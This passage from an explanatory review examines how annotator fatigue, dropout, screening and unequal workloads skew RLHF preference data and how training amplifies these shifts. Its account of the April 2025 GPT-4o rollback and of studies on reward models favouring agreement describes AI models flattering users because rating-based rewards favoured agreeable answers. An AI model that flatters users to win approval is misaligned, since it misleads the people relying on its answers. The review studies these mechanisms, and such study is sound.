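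The shift occurs whether or not raters influence one another or share working conditions. Shared conditions make it harder to measure, though, because people who work together give partly redundant information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard survey formula for the loss of precision, 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between its members' judgments. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the formula gives 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

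These values are illustrative. Nobody has measured f, δ or ρ for AI feedback, and most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content rather than people who compare chatbot answers. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, since strain could also make people impatient with emotional language.

The most direct test would check whether an annotator's preference for unconditional comfort grows as they see more distressing material. That requires individual work histories, which AI companies and their vendors keep private. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also make predictions about finished models. For example, a model affected by strained raters should offer unusually strong comfort in response to distress but not to neutral questions, although a company could also produce this pattern on purpose.

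A planned pilot study would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, using 200 prompts and five answers to each. It would test whether the measures of comforting language work, but it cannot test the hypothesis, because GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train the model.

The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after researchers accounted for changes in topic, model version and instructions. The usual test of a reward model checks whether it predicts judgments held back from training. If strained raters also made those judgments, a model that had learned their bias would score well, and the test would fail to detect the bias. Strain could also make people quit, in which case changed answers and selective dropout would occur together.

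### Do repeated labels measure stable preferences?

The rater state model assumes that annotators have a usual preference, which strain can alter. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often have no such preference. People sometimes answer only because the task requires it, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

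Ghafouri and colleagues take part of their evidence from PRISM, a public data set in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had scored both. In 136 pairs, or 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which suggests that they had no real opinion about it. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Both scores could be sincere, because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive. In the other 80% of pairs, the scores differed by less than 15 points, so many of the scores were reasonably stable.

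A small check in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of rhetorical contrasts in research papers, shows that repeated labels and overall drift can give different impressions of how much an annotator's judgments have changed. Two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items twice and kept 61 and 67 of their original labels. Few of their changes involved the label "annoying". Yet one annotator applied that label to 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day, although the rate was flat within each batch.

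In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of those pairs, Wu presented the rejected answer on the next page as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why they had selected it. Participants explicitly objected in only 9% of the 200 swapped trials. By this measure, 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps.

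Some participants gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made. One had picked an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the "morning star". After the swap, they praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet. Other participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, which suggests they partly remembered it.

The experiment behind the 91% figure tested whether people notice when their chosen answer is replaced, not whether they would choose the same answer again, so the figure is not an error rate for preference data. Ordinary annotation tools do not swap people's answers, and Wu showed only one answer on the explanation page, which made the swap hard to spot. The experiment is stronger evidence against using written explanations to check choices, since people can justify an answer they rejected. Wu also found that participants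 agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which is close to chance, but this compares different people, who may have different tastes.

### The case for practice

Annotators can also improve with experience as they learn the instructions, recognise common errors and settle on how to handle borderline cases. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that annotators sped up over roughly their first 25 tweets. The Setswana students also sped up, and their agreement held at first. One of the picture sorters studied by Mou and colleagues became more accurate early in the session. If Amaya and colleagues are right about honesty, experience improves survey answers as well. A developer who replaced annotators as soon as they seemed bored would lose these gains and keep training models on beginners' mistakes.

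None of these results shows that practice keeps improving judgments for months, and skilled people also get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which they correctly identified 82.7% of healthy mammograms as healthy in the early morning, but only 71.7% in the late morning.

Consistent answers can also be misleading. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the developer meant something else. With practice, a whole panel may come to share the same interpretation, which raises agreement but also shifts their answers in the same direction. This is useful if the developer wants expert fact-checking, but if the panel is supposed to represent ordinary users, experienced annotators may become less like them.

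### When quality control becomes selective attrition

Developers can respond to unreliable judgments by removing the people who gave them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of such removal on PluriHarms, a data set in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided that by the variation in random selections of the same person's ratings. They treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency.

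The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the other half. Across annotators, the inconsistency ratio and the average harm rating had a correlation of −0.65. Removing the less consistent half would raise the panel's average by half the gap, or about 6.6 points, rather than the 13 points that Ghafouri and colleagues describe as the effect of filtering.

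They also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five people and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt was harmful, with a rating of 50 as the cutoff. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed results, 17 prompts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did, so some classifications changed easily whichever half was used.

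The removed annotators may not have been worse. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness. An annotator who carefully separates mild cases from serious ones can therefore look inconsistent by this measure, while one who rates everything on a sensitive theme as harmful will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering by their measure improves a trained model.

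Removing the less consistent members would also be hard to spot in a panel's records, because age, education, income, politics and the other recorded traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. A panel could lose its less consistent half and look as balanced as before, even though its judgments had become stricter.

Even a test that repeats identical pairs can favor one side. Suppose that each of the 500 members of group A in the example panel has an 80% chance of choosing the candid answer each time, and each of the 500 in group B has a 30% chance. The probability of giving the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, for someone in group A and 0.3² + 0.7², or 58%, for someone in group B. If the developer removes everyone who changes their answer on any of three repeated pairs, about 157 members of group A and 98 of group B remain. Average support for the candid answer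 rises from 55% to 61%, although nobody was tired or careless, because the test removes more people from group B, whose preferences are milder.

Removing tired annotators can have a similar effect, because tiredness is not spread evenly among them. Those who work nights, hold a second job or handle the most distressing prompts may fail more attention checks. If their preferences also differ from other annotators', removing them is selective attrition, even if the developer records it as quality control. Developers could instead discard only the sessions in which annotators were tired, or give unreliable judgments less weight, which Ghafouri and colleagues suggest as a milder alternative to exclusion. Both methods keep these annotators on the panel but still reduce the influence of people who are often tired, and of judgments about the prompts that tire them most.

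## Who joins, who is screened out and who answers most

A panel can misrepresent its target population even if nobody quits. Some people never volunteer. Developers and their contractors reject some volunteers through entrance tests and dismiss others for failing agreement checks. Some of those who remain judge many more answers than others, and the reward model learns mostly from their judgments.

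### Who volunteers

Even careful recruiters reach only people who are willing to take part. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 to score chatbot answers out of 100. They used Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. Outside the UK and the US they ran 33 country studies, each with its own quota, because countries with many active Prolific workers would otherwise have dominated. The sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated. Everyone spoke English, and only 10% were unfamiliar with language models. Quotas can balance countries and genders, but researchers can't tell from them whether the Brazilians on Prolific like the same answers as other Brazilians.

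People also have to volunteer again for each new wave. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants, or 35%, took part in the follow-up that Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PRISM-X*. PRISM is a rare public example of a feedback panel with a second wave. Its 65% loss is close to the 63% among Character.AI users, although the number who return also depends on how many people the researchers invite. The returning participants came from 52 countries, down from 75, but this is only weak evidence of selection because a sample a third of the size would probably cover fewer countries anyway.

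Unpaid projects depend even more on enthusiasm. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a public data set built by volunteers and reports a survey of 270 of them, reached through the project's Discord chat. Most were men, and over 95% said they were glad to have contributed. The organisers expected active contributors to be more likely to respond, so people who had lost interest probably had little effect on that figure.

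### Who passes the tests

Early developers chose their annotators in different ways. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-3 who often agreed with one another (76% of the time). Anthropic selected people who wrote well, hoping they would also judge answers well, and its annotators agreed only 63% of the time. In another project, Menick and colleagues used a "super group" of annotators who agreed closely with experts.

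Selecting for agreement makes sense when a question has a correct answer, but on matters of taste it can turn a slim majority into a large one. Suppose applicants to the example panel judge five pairs, each with a candid and a flattering answer, and must match the majority's choice at least four times. Applicants favor the candid answer by 55% to 45% overall. A member of group A, who picks the candid answer 80% of the time, has a 74% chance of passing. A member of group B, who picks it 30% of the time, has a 3% chance. Of the original 500 in each group, about 369 and 15 pass, and support for the candid answer rises from 55% to 78%. If the developer's staff set the test instead and prefer flattery, support falls from 55% to 31%.

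Cai and Li propose a filter of this kind for ordinary users. The platform shows each user answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and counts those who usually pick the stronger model's answer as attentive. Only their choices go into training. The difficulty is that weak preferences look like carelessness. Under Cai and Li's formula, a fully attentive user with a 60% preference for the stronger model behaves exactly like a user who always prefers it but pays one-fifth attention:

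1/2 + 1 × (0.6 − 1/2) = 1/2 + 0.2 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.6

In their main analysis, Cai and Li avoid this problem by assuming that all users have the same average preference, which engineers or language experts can estimate from a few dozen examples. If that assumption is wrong, the filter discards attentive people whose taste differs from the experts'. Cai and Li suggest sorting users into similar groups first, which helps only if the groups reflect the differences in taste.

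Consistency tests may also exclude typical people, not just a careless few. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. Across all annotators, however, only 20% of similar pairs had conflicting scores. If both figures cover the same pairs, the annotators who were inconsistent more than half the time supplied less than 40% of them. The 20% figure therefore makes the typical annotator look more consistent than they were, because it gives more weight to people who rated more pairs.

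### How much each group counts

A group's effective influence is its share of the labels, meaning the recorded judgments that go into training:

effective influence = (remaining members × labels per member) / all labels

In the example panel, 200 members of group A and 400 of group B stayed. Suppose those in group A give one label each and those in group B give three each.

| | Group A | Group B |
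|---|---|---|
| Share of the original panel | 50% | 50% |
| Remaining members | 200 | 400 |
| Labels per member | 1 | 3 |
| Total labels | 200 | 1,200 |
| Effective influence | 14% | 86% |
| Preference for the candid answer | 80% | 30% |

The group that made up half the original population now supplies one label in seven. The pooled preference for the candid answer is (200 × 80% + 1,200 × 30%) / 1,400, or 37%. Dropout had already lowered it from 55% to 46.7%, and the unequal workloads lower it by another 9.5 points. If nobody had left but the workloads had been just as uneven, it would have been 42.5%, so in this example unequal workloads alone lower the preference more than dropout alone.

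The size of the shift depends on whether heavy contributors have different tastes:

pooled average − average per person = covariance(labels, preference) / average labels per person

The covariance measures how the number of labels a person gives varies with their preferences. If people who give many labels prefer the same answers as everyone else, the covariance is zero and the average is unaffected. The developer can count each person's labels from its own records, but it needs judgments from people who give few labels to find out whether their preferences differ.

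Pay can create such differences. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), an Anthropic study in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers, describes workers who reused a template asking for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for some group. By changing the letter and the group, they could produce many entries with little thought and earn more for their time. Paying per comparison similarly gives the fastest annotators more influence, whether or not they are good judges.

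### How concentrated the labels are

Public data sets differ widely in how many judgments they take from each person. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared their own Community Alignment data set with PRISM and with HH-RLHF, which Anthropic collected in its early work on helpful and harmless assistants. The averages below are the number of comparisons in each data set divided by the number of annotators.

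| Data set | Comparisons | Annotators | Average per annotator | Median per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 | Unknown |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 | 19 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 | 67 |

Most of the labels in PRISM and Community Alignment probably did not come from a handful of people. When a few people contribute most of the labels, the average number per person is usually well above the median, but in both datasets the two are almost equal. PRISM asked everyone for six conversations, which kept workloads similar. Community Alignment paid its annotators by the hour, at $28 to $90 depending on their education and country, so they earned nothing extra by rushing.

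The public HH-RLHF data do not identify who made each judgment, so nobody can calculate individual influence from them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives partial information. The project had about 30 selected workers, roughly half from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and half from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Mechanical Turk supplied 80–85% of the comparisons each week. If nearly all of those came from the selected workers, about 15 people produced most of the data, and each made on average four to six times as many comparisons as an Upwork worker.

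These data sets also differ in how much they reward agreeing with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to measure how much each answer agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators favored the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

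Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that the differences depend partly on who was asked, but the three groups also judged different prompts and answers under different instructions. In Community Alignment, the two answers were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, compared with 40% in HH-RLHF, so a smaller share of its pairs could show a preference for the more agreeable answer. Among the pairs that weren't tied, people chose the more agreeable answer 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in the other two data sets, so ties explain only part of the difference.

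None of these figures describes the panels behind today's leading chatbots. Lambert writes that professional workforces generate the data for the most popular models. Lambert also says it is an open question whether developers maintain a diverse population and how many people they need to represent one.

### Why user ratings are missing not at random

Users of a finished product decide how much to use it and whether to rate its answers. A group's effective influence is therefore its share of all ratings, or (number of users × conversations per user × ratings per conversation) ÷ total ratings.

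Some people use chatbots much more than others. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examined chat histories donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that the middle half of users had between 15 and 193 conversations. If everyone rated the same share of their conversations, a user at the top of that range would supply about 13 times as many ratings as one at the bottom. About two-thirds of the donors were men, so women would also have less influence on the ratings, although people who donate their histories may not resemble other users.

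The chance of a rating also depends on what the rating would have been. Someone whose chatbot has invented a train timetable has a reason to click thumbs-down, while someone who got a decent answer may simply move on. Ratings are therefore missing not at random, even among similar users asking about the same topic. If q is the share of answers that satisfy users, r₊ the chance that a satisfied user rates, and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied user does,

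share of ratings that are thumbs-up = q r₊ / (q r₊ + (1 − q) r₋)

If 62.5% of answers satisfy users but dissatisfied users are five times as likely to rate, only 25% of the ratings are thumbs-up.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, used a simulation to test how far statistical methods can undo this bias. They took about 10,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored and counted scores of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, which made the true share of satisfactory answers 62.5%. They sorted the answers into 18 topics and simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each topic had a base response rate between 2% and 12%, and dissatisfied users were more likely to respond, up to a limit that the researchers varied. The table gives the error of each estimate in percentage points.

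| Limit on how much likelier dissatisfied users were to respond | Raw ratings | Weighted by topic | Corrected with assumed response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 times | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 times | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 times | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The abstract gives the raw error as 25 to 43 points, but the range in the detailed results starts at 2.5 points. The full correction kept the error between 4 and 13 points, but it made the estimate worse when satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, because it corrected for a bias that was not there. Weighting by topic, a form of post-stratification, helps when users rate some topics more often than others, but it cannot correct bias within a topic.

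No one can tell from the ratings alone how large that bias is. Suppose users rate 100 of 1,000 answers, giving 25 a thumbs-up and 75 a thumbs-down. Each row below fits these counts exactly.

| Answers that satisfied users | Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 15% |
| 62.5% | 4% | 20% |

Collecting more ratings does not show which row is right, because there are three unknowns and only two counts. With a limit of 10 times, the statistical models without outside information on response rates missed the true share by 22 to 33 points.

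Morandi and Viswanathan's successful model starts from the assumption that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to rate, with a wide margin for error. They suggest a company can set these values from its dashboard. But the dashboard shows the share of interactions that receive a thumbs-up, which is the share that satisfy the user (q) multiplied by the rate at which satisfied users rate (r₊), so the company still has to guess q. If thumbs-down are twice as common as thumbs-up, the bias could be anywhere from almost none to severe, because dissatisfied users would be 0.9 times as likely to rate as satisfied users if q is 30% and 4.7 times as likely if q is 70%.

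The simulation also favored the method, because its basic response rates averaged exactly the assumed 7%. Still, with a limit of 10 times, the model's 95% interval for the share of satisfactory answers ran from 38% to 72%. The interval contained the true value but was too wide to show a developer whether most answers were satisfactory. A company could replace the guess with outside knowledge by asking a random sample of users, including those who never click, whether they were satisfied.

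### What a copied answer reveals

Developers can also learn from actions such as copying or sharing an answer. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat a copy as a sign that the user both liked the answer and acted on it. An uncopied answer may have been bad, or the user may have liked it but had no reason to copy it.

Suppose users like 60% of both factual and conversational answers, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the conversational answers they like. They then copy 30% of all factual answers and 3% of all conversational ones. A reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure will score factual answers much higher, although users like both kinds equally often. People who paste answers into reports will therefore influence the reward model more than people who use the chatbot for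 conversation.

Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate q, the chance that the user likes an answer, and another to estimate t, the chance that the user acts. They use both to judge the uncopied answers:

P(liked | not copied) = q(1 − t) / (1 − qt)

In the example, users liked 43% of the uncopied factual answers and 59% of the uncopied conversational ones. Wang and colleagues tested the method by hiding labels in three public data sets and simulating users' actions. On one, UltraFeedback, their reward model explained 52% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 15% for a model that counted all uncopied answers as bad. Its advantage was largest when users rarely acted on answers they liked.

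The method is unbiased only if its estimated probabilities are correct, and researchers cannot check them using only a log of copies. A 30% copy rate could mean that users like 60% of answers and copy half of those, or like half and copy 60% of those. At least some dissatisfied users give a thumbs-down, but a log of copies contains no definite dislikes.

### The GPT-4o rollback

User ratings probably helped make GPT-4o worse in April 2025, when OpenAI released a sycophantic update that had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward. OpenAI first tried to reduce the flattery by changing the model's instructions, then restored the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account, OpenAI says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the problem. It also suspects changes to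 the model's memory and newer training data, but does not separate their effects.

Before the launch, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway, partly because of good results among test users. The case is good evidence that users can favorably rate a model that its developer soon judges harmful. It is much weaker evidence of selective rating, because OpenAI's accounts do not include how many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users rated responses, how many ratings the most active users gave, or whether users who gave ratings liked flattery more than those who never did.

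A few enthusiastic raters may have had too much influence, but flattery may also appeal to most people when they judge a single answer. PRISM offers some support for the second explanation. Its participants had roughly equal influence, yet Kirk, Liu and colleagues found that training on their ratings made models more sycophantic. The participants who returned two years later preferred those models to the original. But Community Alignment's annotators showed almost no overall preference for agreeable answers, so the appeal of flattery may depend on who is judging and how the developer asks. In its pre-launch test, OpenAI had also looked at usage patterns, which include people who never rate anything, but it did not publish separate results for them.

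OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and might let interested users test models before release. Neither change removes self-selection, because the testers would be volunteers and long-term satisfaction is easiest to measure among people who keep using ChatGPT, a group that excludes anyone who quit because of the flattery.

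## How a changed panel changes the model

When a panel's membership changes, the reward model learns a different average preference, and training can turn a small change in that average into a large change in the model's answers. If the new answers drive away more of the people who dislike them, the next wave of judgments will be more one-sided. Researchers have measured parts of this process in language models, but the evidence for the rest comes from calculation and simulation.

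### From the panel's average to the model's answers

Suppose two groups judge the same pair of answers and the developer pools their judgments. The share that favors the candid answer is

P = share of A × P(A) + share of B × P(B)

P(A) and P(B) are the rates at which the two groups prefer the candid answer, and each group's share is the fraction of the labels it provides. Before anyone leaves the example panel, P is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30%, or 55%. Once group A has shrunk to a third of the panel, P falls to 46.7%.

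A reward model that fits these judgments exactly sets the difference between the two scores to the log-odds of P:

r(candid) − r(flattering) = ln(P / (1 − P))

The candid answer leads by 0.20 points with the original panel and trails by 0.13 with the members who stayed. This swing of a third of a point looks minor, since even an answer with a full point's lead is preferred only 73% of the time.

The last training step magnifies the swing. Developers maximise the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model, and the answer probabilities that do this best follow an exact formula:

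π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, and the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. When β is 0.1, dividing by it makes every difference in reward ten times as large. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, training has these effects:

| Who supplies the labels | Judgments for the candid answer | Candid answers, β = 1 | Candid answers, β = 0.1 | Candid answers, β = 0.01 |
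|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| Stayers, equal workloads | 46.7% | 46.7% | 21% | under 0.01% |
| Stayers, group B giving three labels each | 37% | 37% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |

With β at 0.1, a change of 8 points in the panel's average becomes a change of 67 points in the model's behaviour.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the two-answer version of this result and reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. In its example, 80% of people prefer one answer, and a model trained with β at 0.1 gives that answer 99.9999% of the time. Without any penalty, a model would give only the majority's answer, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. A small β has nearly the same effect, so losing panel members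 matters most when it changes which answer has the majority.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) draws the same lesson for any mistake in combining people's judgments: an error that looks minor in the reward model can grow during the last step. (That paper defines β the other way round, so a larger β there means stronger optimisation.)

The exaggeration can be avoided. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, one that rewards variety and one that keeps the model close to its starting point. With the weight on variety set to 1, the model in the example would give the candid answer 55% of the time before the dropout and 46.7% afterwards, matching the panel. In their experiments with a small open model, however, a setting between the usual one and full proportionality worked best, because too much variety lowered the quality of the answers. One reason may be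 that some disagreement in the data is error, which is better for a model to ignore than to reproduce.

### When the effect would be small

The calculation assumes that both groups judge the same pair, that the reward model fits their judgments exactly, that training reaches its theoretical optimum, and that nothing else influences the model. Relaxing these assumptions often shrinks the effect.

Suppose the groups mostly agree, with group A preferring the candid answer 95% of the time and group B 85%. The same dropout would lower P from 90% to 88.3%. With β at 0.1, the model would give the candid answer more than 99.99% of the time both before and after the dropout.

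Training also changes a model little if it already gives the same answer almost every time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the change in how often a model does something is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often it did so before training. If the starting model gave the candid answer 99.9% of the time, training on the original panel's feedback would raise the rate to 99.99%, and training on the stayers' feedback would lower it to 99.6%.

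Other rewards can outweigh the panel. If a separate test of honesty added half a point to the candid answer's score, the model would give that answer 99.9% of the time with the original panel and 97.5% with the stayers. Keeping old data also partly protects a developer. If only the last of twelve equal monthly batches comes from the changed panel, P falls to 54.3% and the candid answer's rate drops from 88% to 85%. However, judgments of old models' answers become outdated.

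Real prompts also have far more than two possible answers, so average scores can be misleading. Shapira and colleagues proved that weak optimisation makes a model more flattering if flattering answers score higher than corrections on average. Under strong optimisation, extreme scores matter more, so a few flattering answers with exceptionally high scores can make the model more flattering even if corrections score higher on average.

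Researchers tested the link between reward scores and behaviour with prompts in which a user says something false. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. This is evidence that the direction of the reward gap, the difference in average score between agreeing and correcting, determines which way the model's behaviour moves. The experiment did not measure how much a change in panel members would move the gap.

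Two experiments with human feedback show a similar exaggeration. Kirk and colleagues found that people preferred longer answers, and a model trained on their ratings wrote substantially longer ones. Much of the trained models' advantage in ratings disappeared when the researchers controlled for length. When Han and colleagues trained most heavily on users' Love reactions, the model said a stylised "Bye!" in 2.8% of its turns, four times the usual rate. If people who like short answers or brisk endings leave a panel, training on the remaining feedback could push a model further in these directions.

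### Training the same model on different people

The best way to test how a panel's composition affects a model is to train identical models on judgments from different people. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,095 participants from the United States and Germany. Each participant rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. The researchers divided the ratings by the participants' gender, politics or ethnicity, took equal numbers from each group, and trained seven models on each set. They then used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

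| Raters compared | Quality scored | Average difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

Ali and colleagues describe these as differences of about 3 to 5 percentage points. They are statistically detectable but modest. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between women's and men's ratings. How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than the raters' gender. When they replaced the individual ratings with a majority vote, toxicity fell by only 0.158.

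These figures also compare panels made up entirely of one group with panels entirely of the other, whereas dropout usually changes only part of a panel. If the effect were proportional to a group's share, a fall from one half to one third, as in the example panel, would produce a sixth of the full difference, or less than 0.01.

This is much smaller than the 67 points in the calculation, probably for several reasons. The calculation concerns one pair of answers on which the panel is almost evenly split, while Ali and colleagues averaged over many prompts, including some on which the groups presumably agreed. The calculation also defines the groups by their taste, whereas real demographic groups are much more mixed. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models also had few ratings to learn from and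 probably stopped well short of the theoretical optimum.

Conservatives rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberals did, yet models trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower on emotional awareness, so a model does not simply copy its raters. Ratings from people who are already satisfied may change a model less. The lower scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness, and the conservative participants might judge it differently.

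Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, found a larger difference. From 1,394 PRISM participants, they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched American adults in age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on the whole pool's judgments and another on the panel's. To compare the copies, they generated 3,000 questions from 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project, and had GPT-5.2 rank the models' answers. The copy trained on the panel's judgments won 61.8% of its comparisons with the copy trained on everyone's, where 50% would mean no difference.

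The panel's demographic balance probably doesn't explain all of this gain. Training on the 145 people gave each of them equal influence, while training on the whole pool gave more influence to people who had produced more pairs. Only 56 of the 145 belonged to PRISM's American sample. Stronger evidence comes from a third copy, which Sana and colleagues trained on nearly everyone's judgments, weighting each person by their chance of selection for such a panel. On average, this weighting has the same goal as drawing a panel, yet the third copy won only 52.0% of its comparisons with the unweighted one. If balance alone had produced the gain, the panel and the weights should have done about equally well.

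The remaining difference may come from the particular people drawn, or from repeated training on a tenth of the data. Sana and colleagues shortened the training to check whether the small panel's model had done better only because training had changed it more, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. But they trained on only one panel of 145 people, so it is unclear how much another draw would have changed the result.

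Training a model on a group's material can make it represent that group less well. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' answers with those of surveyed populations before and after fine-tuning towards German or Mexican culture. Across 1,440 comparisons for each culture, covering demographic subgroups, German fine-tuning improved the match in 42.5% and worsened it in 49.7%, while Mexican fine-tuning improved it in 40.8% and worsened it in 48.5%. Within Germany and Mexico themselves, the match improved in 18 of 48 comparisons each. Exaggeration may be part of the reason, because a model that always gives a group's most popular answer matches the spread of its opinions poorly. A panel dominated by stayers may therefore not produce a model that represents them.

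### When the model drives people away

Dropout can change the model, but changes in the model can also cause people to drop out, and the two effects can then reinforce each other. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) gave the best-known mathematical account of this in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, using systems that learn from their own users, such as speech recognisers. People whose accents the system handles badly stop using it, so the next version learns from fewer of them and handles their accents even worse.

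In their model, the expected number of users from group k changes from one round to the next as follows:

users next round = users now × ν(R) + b

R is the average loss of users in group k, which measures how badly the current system serves them. The function ν gives the fraction who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b is the number of new users who join the group each round. The developer then trains a new system to minimise the average loss over everyone present, so larger groups count for more.

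A fixed point is a set of group sizes that stays the same because arrivals exactly replace departures. It is stable if the groups return to those sizes after a small disturbance and unstable if the disturbance grows.

Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of users, one that wants the system to output −1 and one that wants +1. A user's loss is the squared distance between the output and the number they want. The mean of the numbers users want gives the lowest average loss, so with equal groups the system outputs 0 and everyone has a loss of 1. If a fraction e^(−loss) of users stay, 37% of each group remain, and equal numbers of newcomers keep the groups equal.

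For this kind of symmetrical case, they derived a condition under which equality is unstable:

sensitivity of the losses > (1 − ν) / (−ν′ / K)

The left side measures how strongly a change in the groups' shares affects their losses. On the right, ν′ is the rate at which retention changes as the loss rises, and K is the number of groups. In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is about 3.4, so equal shares are unstable.

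If the +1 group becomes 1% larger and the other group 1% smaller, the model's output moves to 0.01. The larger group's loss falls from 1 to 0.98, so slightly more of its members stay, while the smaller group's loss rises to 1.02. After the next newcomers arrive, the larger group is about 1.1% above its original size and the smaller group about 1.1% below. The imbalance grows by roughly 10% a round at first, even though nobody prefers one group to the other.

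It eventually brings the output close to +1. The smaller group still gains newcomers, so it never disappears, but its share shrinks towards zero because the larger group loses almost no one and keeps growing.

Equality could be stable if the losses were less sensitive to the groups' shares or if users were more tolerant. Hashimoto and colleagues also tried measuring loss as plain distance instead of squared distance. The best output is then the median, which jumps to the larger group's number as soon as that group has a majority, and no amount of tolerance makes equality stable.

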